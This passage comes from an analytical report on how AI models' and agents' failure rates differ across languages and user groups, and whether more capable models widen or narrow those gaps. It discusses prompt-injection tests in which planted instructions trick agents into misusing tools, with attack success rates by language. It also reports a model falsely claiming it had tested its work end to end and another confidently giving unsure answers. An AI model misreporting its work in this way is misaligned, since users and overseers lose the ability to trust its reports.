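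Scores reported as a percentage of the English score don't show how often a model fails, so they can't be used to calculate a failure ratio. The system card for Opus 4.8 has the full scores, including an average for 12 low-resource languages such as Igbo, Somali and Nepali. The table shows the failure rates calculated from those scores.

| Model | English failures | Low-resource failures | Gap in points | Ratio | Worst language |
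|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 12.6 | 2.5 | Igbo |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.6% | 13.8% | 7.2 | 2.1 | Igbo |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | 12.6% | 5.5 | 1.8 | Igbo |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 5.0 | 1.7 | Yoruba |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7% | 9.7% | 4.0 | 1.7 | Kyrgyz |

Both the gap and the ratio fell from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but the ratio fell partly because Opus 4.8 did slightly worse in English. If its English failure rate had stayed at 6.6%, the ratio would have been 1.9. These figures are somewhat more credible because Anthropic published them even though they put two rivals ahead of its own models.

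Results for individual users can also differ from the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest gap overall, but a Kyrgyz speaker would get slightly more correct answers from GPT-5.4. Opus 4.8 failed 17.1% of the questions in Igbo and 9.1% in Nepali, though both count as low-resource languages.

The ratios are less reliable than the gaps. All five models score between 91.8% and 94.3% in English, which may be close to the highest score the test allows. Tests often contain items that nobody can get right. Anthropic found that roughly a quarter of the 108 office, shopping and research tasks in Toolathlon were impossible as published. If 5% of the MMLU questions had wrong answer keys in every language, removing them would raise the ratio to about 5.5 for Opus 4.7 and 3.6 for Opus 4.8. The ratio would still fall from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but the remaining disadvantage would be far larger than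 in the table.

Newer models seem to have narrowed the gap further. Mythos 5 averaged 93.2% across all the languages in Global-MMLU, compared with 90.4% for Opus 4.8, although the settings differed. Fable 5.2's score in Yoruba was 98.5% of its English score. If we assume an English score of 94%, it failed 6.0% of the questions in English and 7.4% in Yoruba, or 1.2 times as many. Opus 4.8 failed 2.2 times as many in Yoruba as in English.

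These results don't prove that skills carried over from English, because Anthropic may also have trained the later models on more text in low-resource languages. It describes continuing research to close the gap. Yoruba speakers benefit either way, but the explanation matters for other groups, because skills that carry over would also help people no developer has thought about, while targeted training would not.

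#### From exam questions to actions

Agents' scores drop much more outside English than these exam scores do. On Global-MMLU, GPT-5.4 scored 1.8 points lower in 15 well-resourced languages than in English. As an agent on the corrected GAIA tasks, it scored 8.4 points lower in five languages than in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.2 points on the exam and 11.4 as an agent. Hofman and colleagues argue that tests of a model alone can't establish how reliable an agent built on it will be in another language, because a small misreading can lead to a wrong plan or a wrong tool call.

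Their own GAIA results show no clear narrowing of the gap. Average scores outside English were about 8 points lower than in English with GPT-4o, 12 with the newer o1 and 10 with GPT-5-mini. From GPT-4o to o1, the success rate rose by 7 points in English but only 4 in the other languages. Faulty translations probably explain some of that difference, since they held down only the scores outside English.

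The test on six invented websites, which had carefully checked translations, included two models from one product line, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. The average loss in Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic was 10.0 points for the older model and 12.6 for the newer one. The loss grew in the first three languages and shrank in Amharic. GPT-6 Luna also did slightly worse in English, so the newer model was no better at these tasks. With only one pair of models, the change could easily be due to chance.

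#### Asking when unsure

The idea that better agents ask when they are unsure has the weakest support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

A model can become more accurate and still give more wrong answers if it attempts questions it used to decline. Suppose the old model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and says "I don't know" to 20. The new one answers 68 correctly, gets 22 wrong and says "I don't know" to 10. Most users would prefer the new model. But for someone whose requests an agent often misreads, "I don't know" could be the only warning, and the new model gives it half as often.

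Opus 5's results concern factual questions, and an agent may behave differently when a request is ambiguous. But an agent that asks more often must also ask the right people, and it has no reason to ask someone if it hasn't detected that it misheard them. The voice agents that collected names and email addresses, for example, made no extra checks for the voice they served worst.

### The argument that the gap will grow

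The pessimistic argument is that more capable agents widen the gap, because developers improve what they measure and charge more for their best agents, while users hand over riskier tasks as agents get better and check the work less as errors become rare.

#### What developers measure

Results on the MAPS security tasks show uneven progress across languages. These tasks try to trick an agent into misusing its tools, for instance with an instruction planted in a document. When the agent ran on Qwen2-7B, a small open model from 2024, the attacks succeeded 48.2% of the time in English and 57.2% on average in the other 11 languages. With GPT-5-mini, they succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% in the others. Both rates fell, but the gap between them grew from 9 points to 15, and the ratio from 1.2 to 1.4.

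Developers' priorities may help explain which language each model was safest in. Attacks on Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded least often in Chinese, at 44.7%. Chinese was GPT-5-mini's worst language, at 58.7%. Hofman and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to its strong training in Chinese. The two models differ in size and maker as well as age, so the comparison can't show that security gaps are growing over time.

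The rise in Yoruba scores also supports this premise, because Yoruba has a row in Anthropic's table and staff can see when it falls behind. The table has no row for speakers of African American Vernacular English, people with slurred speech or people with only one name. Even for Yoruba, the published scores come from multiple-choice tests, which Anthropic warns may miss fluency, grammar and cultural awareness. A model could answer the test questions correctly and still misread an ordinary message asking for a refund.

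Competition between developers may not fix this. Toups and colleagues studied commercial recognition systems and found that when a system improved, it seldom improved on the cases that every system got wrong.

#### What a cheaper model costs each group

Smaller models usually cost less, but their performance drops more from English to languages with little training text. The table shows scores for Anthropic's models from late 2026, again as a percentage of each model's English score on Global-MMLU.

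| Model, largest loss last | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Moving from Fable to Haiku lowers this relative score by 1.7 points for a Spanish speaker and 11.5 points for a Yoruba speaker. Both also lose whatever an English speaker loses by choosing the smaller model. The effects of income and language can therefore compound, because a Yoruba speaker who can afford only the cheapest agent loses much more than an English speaker with the same budget.

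The difference between model sizes has shrunk. A generation earlier, Opus 4.1's score in Yoruba was 80.3% of its English score, while Haiku 4.5's was only 52.7%. Haiku 5.5 does better on this measure than Opus 4.1 did, although on a different version of the test. People with cheap agents may therefore get roughly the performance that people with expensive ones had a year or so earlier.

The most expensive model is not always the best, either. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

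Bargaining is an exception because the outcome depends on how an agent compares with the one on the other side. Zhu and colleagues had six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 negotiate with one another and with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in their study. The larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. If every agent improved equally, the person with the weaker one would still get the worse price. Falling model prices help that person only if they narrow the gap in skill between the two agents.

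#### Riskier tasks and fewer checks

Model scores can't show whether people delegate riskier tasks and check less as agents improve, so finding out requires data on users. Together, the two changes would greatly increase the average loss per error. Suppose users of the old agent in the opening example miss a quarter of its errors and lose $20 on each one they miss, while with the new agent they miss half and lose $40. The average loss per error would rise from $5 to $20.

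| | Old agent, 10 tasks | New agent, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, group A | $10 | $80 |
| Expected harm, group B | $15 | $160 |
| Difference | $5 | $80 |

The failure gap has fallen by 60%, but the difference in harm is 16 times as large. Extra failures account for a factor of four, missed checks for a factor of two, and larger losses for another factor of two.

People may check less as agents become more capable. Users learn to look at the results when an agent fails three tasks in ten, but not when it fails one in 25. The best models also still give false reassurance. Anthropic lists, among Mythos 5's shortcomings, a case where the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not.

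But group B might stay more careful, because its members run into twice as many errors. If they miss only 30% of the new agent's errors while group A misses half, their expected harm falls from $160 to $96, close to group A's $80. Staying careful takes time, and it protects people less when they can't easily check the agent's work, as is the case for many blind users.

Group B might also delegate less, like the blind people who didn't let an agent handle their banking. If each member delegated 40 tasks, compared with 100 in group A, they would each have fewer failures (3.2, compared with four), but the agent would complete less than half as much work for them.

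### Why a snapshot of different models is not a trend

The phone-call tests seem to offer direct evidence that more capable agents serve users less equally. In the retail tasks, OpenAI's agent did best with clear American voices but lost the largest share of its success, 37%, when the calls had accents, noise and interruptions. Ray and colleagues suggest that higher capability doesn't protect against difficult speech and may even increase its effect.

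Across all the tasks, the pattern is weaker. xAI's agent had the best score with clear voices, 51%, but OpenAI's still lost the largest share. A higher starting score also leaves more room to fall. Google's retail score began at 45%, so a drop much larger than OpenAI's 26 points would have brought it close to zero. Even under the difficult conditions, OpenAI's agent completed the most retail calls, 45%, compared with 39% for xAI's and 30% for Google's. A caller with a strong accent on a noisy street would therefore have had little reason to choose a less capable agent.

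The larger problem is that these agents come from three companies and differ in more than capability. Differences in training data, in the voices their developers tested and in how they handle interruptions could also explain why one agent loses more than another. Three agents are too few to separate the effect of capability from the effects of these other differences.

The Global-MMLU scores also compare models at a single point in time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the best English score, has the smallest gap in low-resource languages, and Sonnet 4.6, which has the worst English score, has the largest. Taken alone, these scores suggest that progress closes gaps, while the phone calls suggest that it widens them.

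Likewise, comparing Haiku with Fable shows how much performance a Yoruba speaker loses today by choosing the smaller model, but it can't predict how the next Haiku will perform, because developers can change the training data as well as the model's size. Between 2025 and 2026, Haiku's relative score in Yoruba rose by 34 points while it remained the smallest model in its family.

Successive models from one product line are better evidence, especially when the developer reruns the older models on the same test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Even then, the result applies only to that developer and that task.

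### The gap, the ratio and total harm

The failure gap between English and low-resource languages has narrowed considerably on exam questions, at least in Anthropic's models. The switch of test is unlikely to explain the change, which is large and consistent across model sizes. There is no good evidence yet that the gap has narrowed for agents that carry out tasks. It should eventually shrink on short, routine jobs as success rates approach 100%, but on long jobs that agents mostly fail today, it could widen for some time first. The Yoruba result shouldn't be extended to dialects, accents, disabilities or unusual records, because no comparable data track these from one model to the next.

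The failure ratio fell on exam questions between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so it does not have to rise as models improve, although the opening example might suggest that it does. Among agents it rose slightly, from 1.1 with GPT-4o to 1.2 with o1 in GAIA, and from 1.7 with GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.8 with GPT-6 Luna on the invented websites. Unsolvable tasks may have held the GAIA ratios down. More increases seem likely as agents start to succeed at long tasks, because disadvantages that were hidden by widespread failure will become visible.

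No study has followed losses by group as agents improved, so it is uncertain whether the difference in total harm between groups has grown or shrunk. Overall harm from agents' errors has probably risen because millions of people began using personal agents in the autumn of 2026. For the difference between two groups to shrink, the gap in their failure rates has to fall faster than use, missed errors and the size of losses together grow. With that gap at two-fifths of its old level and use at ten times its old level, the average loss per failure, including failures that people catch, would have to fall by more than three-quarters. Better agents alone are unlikely to achieve this, but spending caps and easier refunds could, because they limit the loss when an agent fails.
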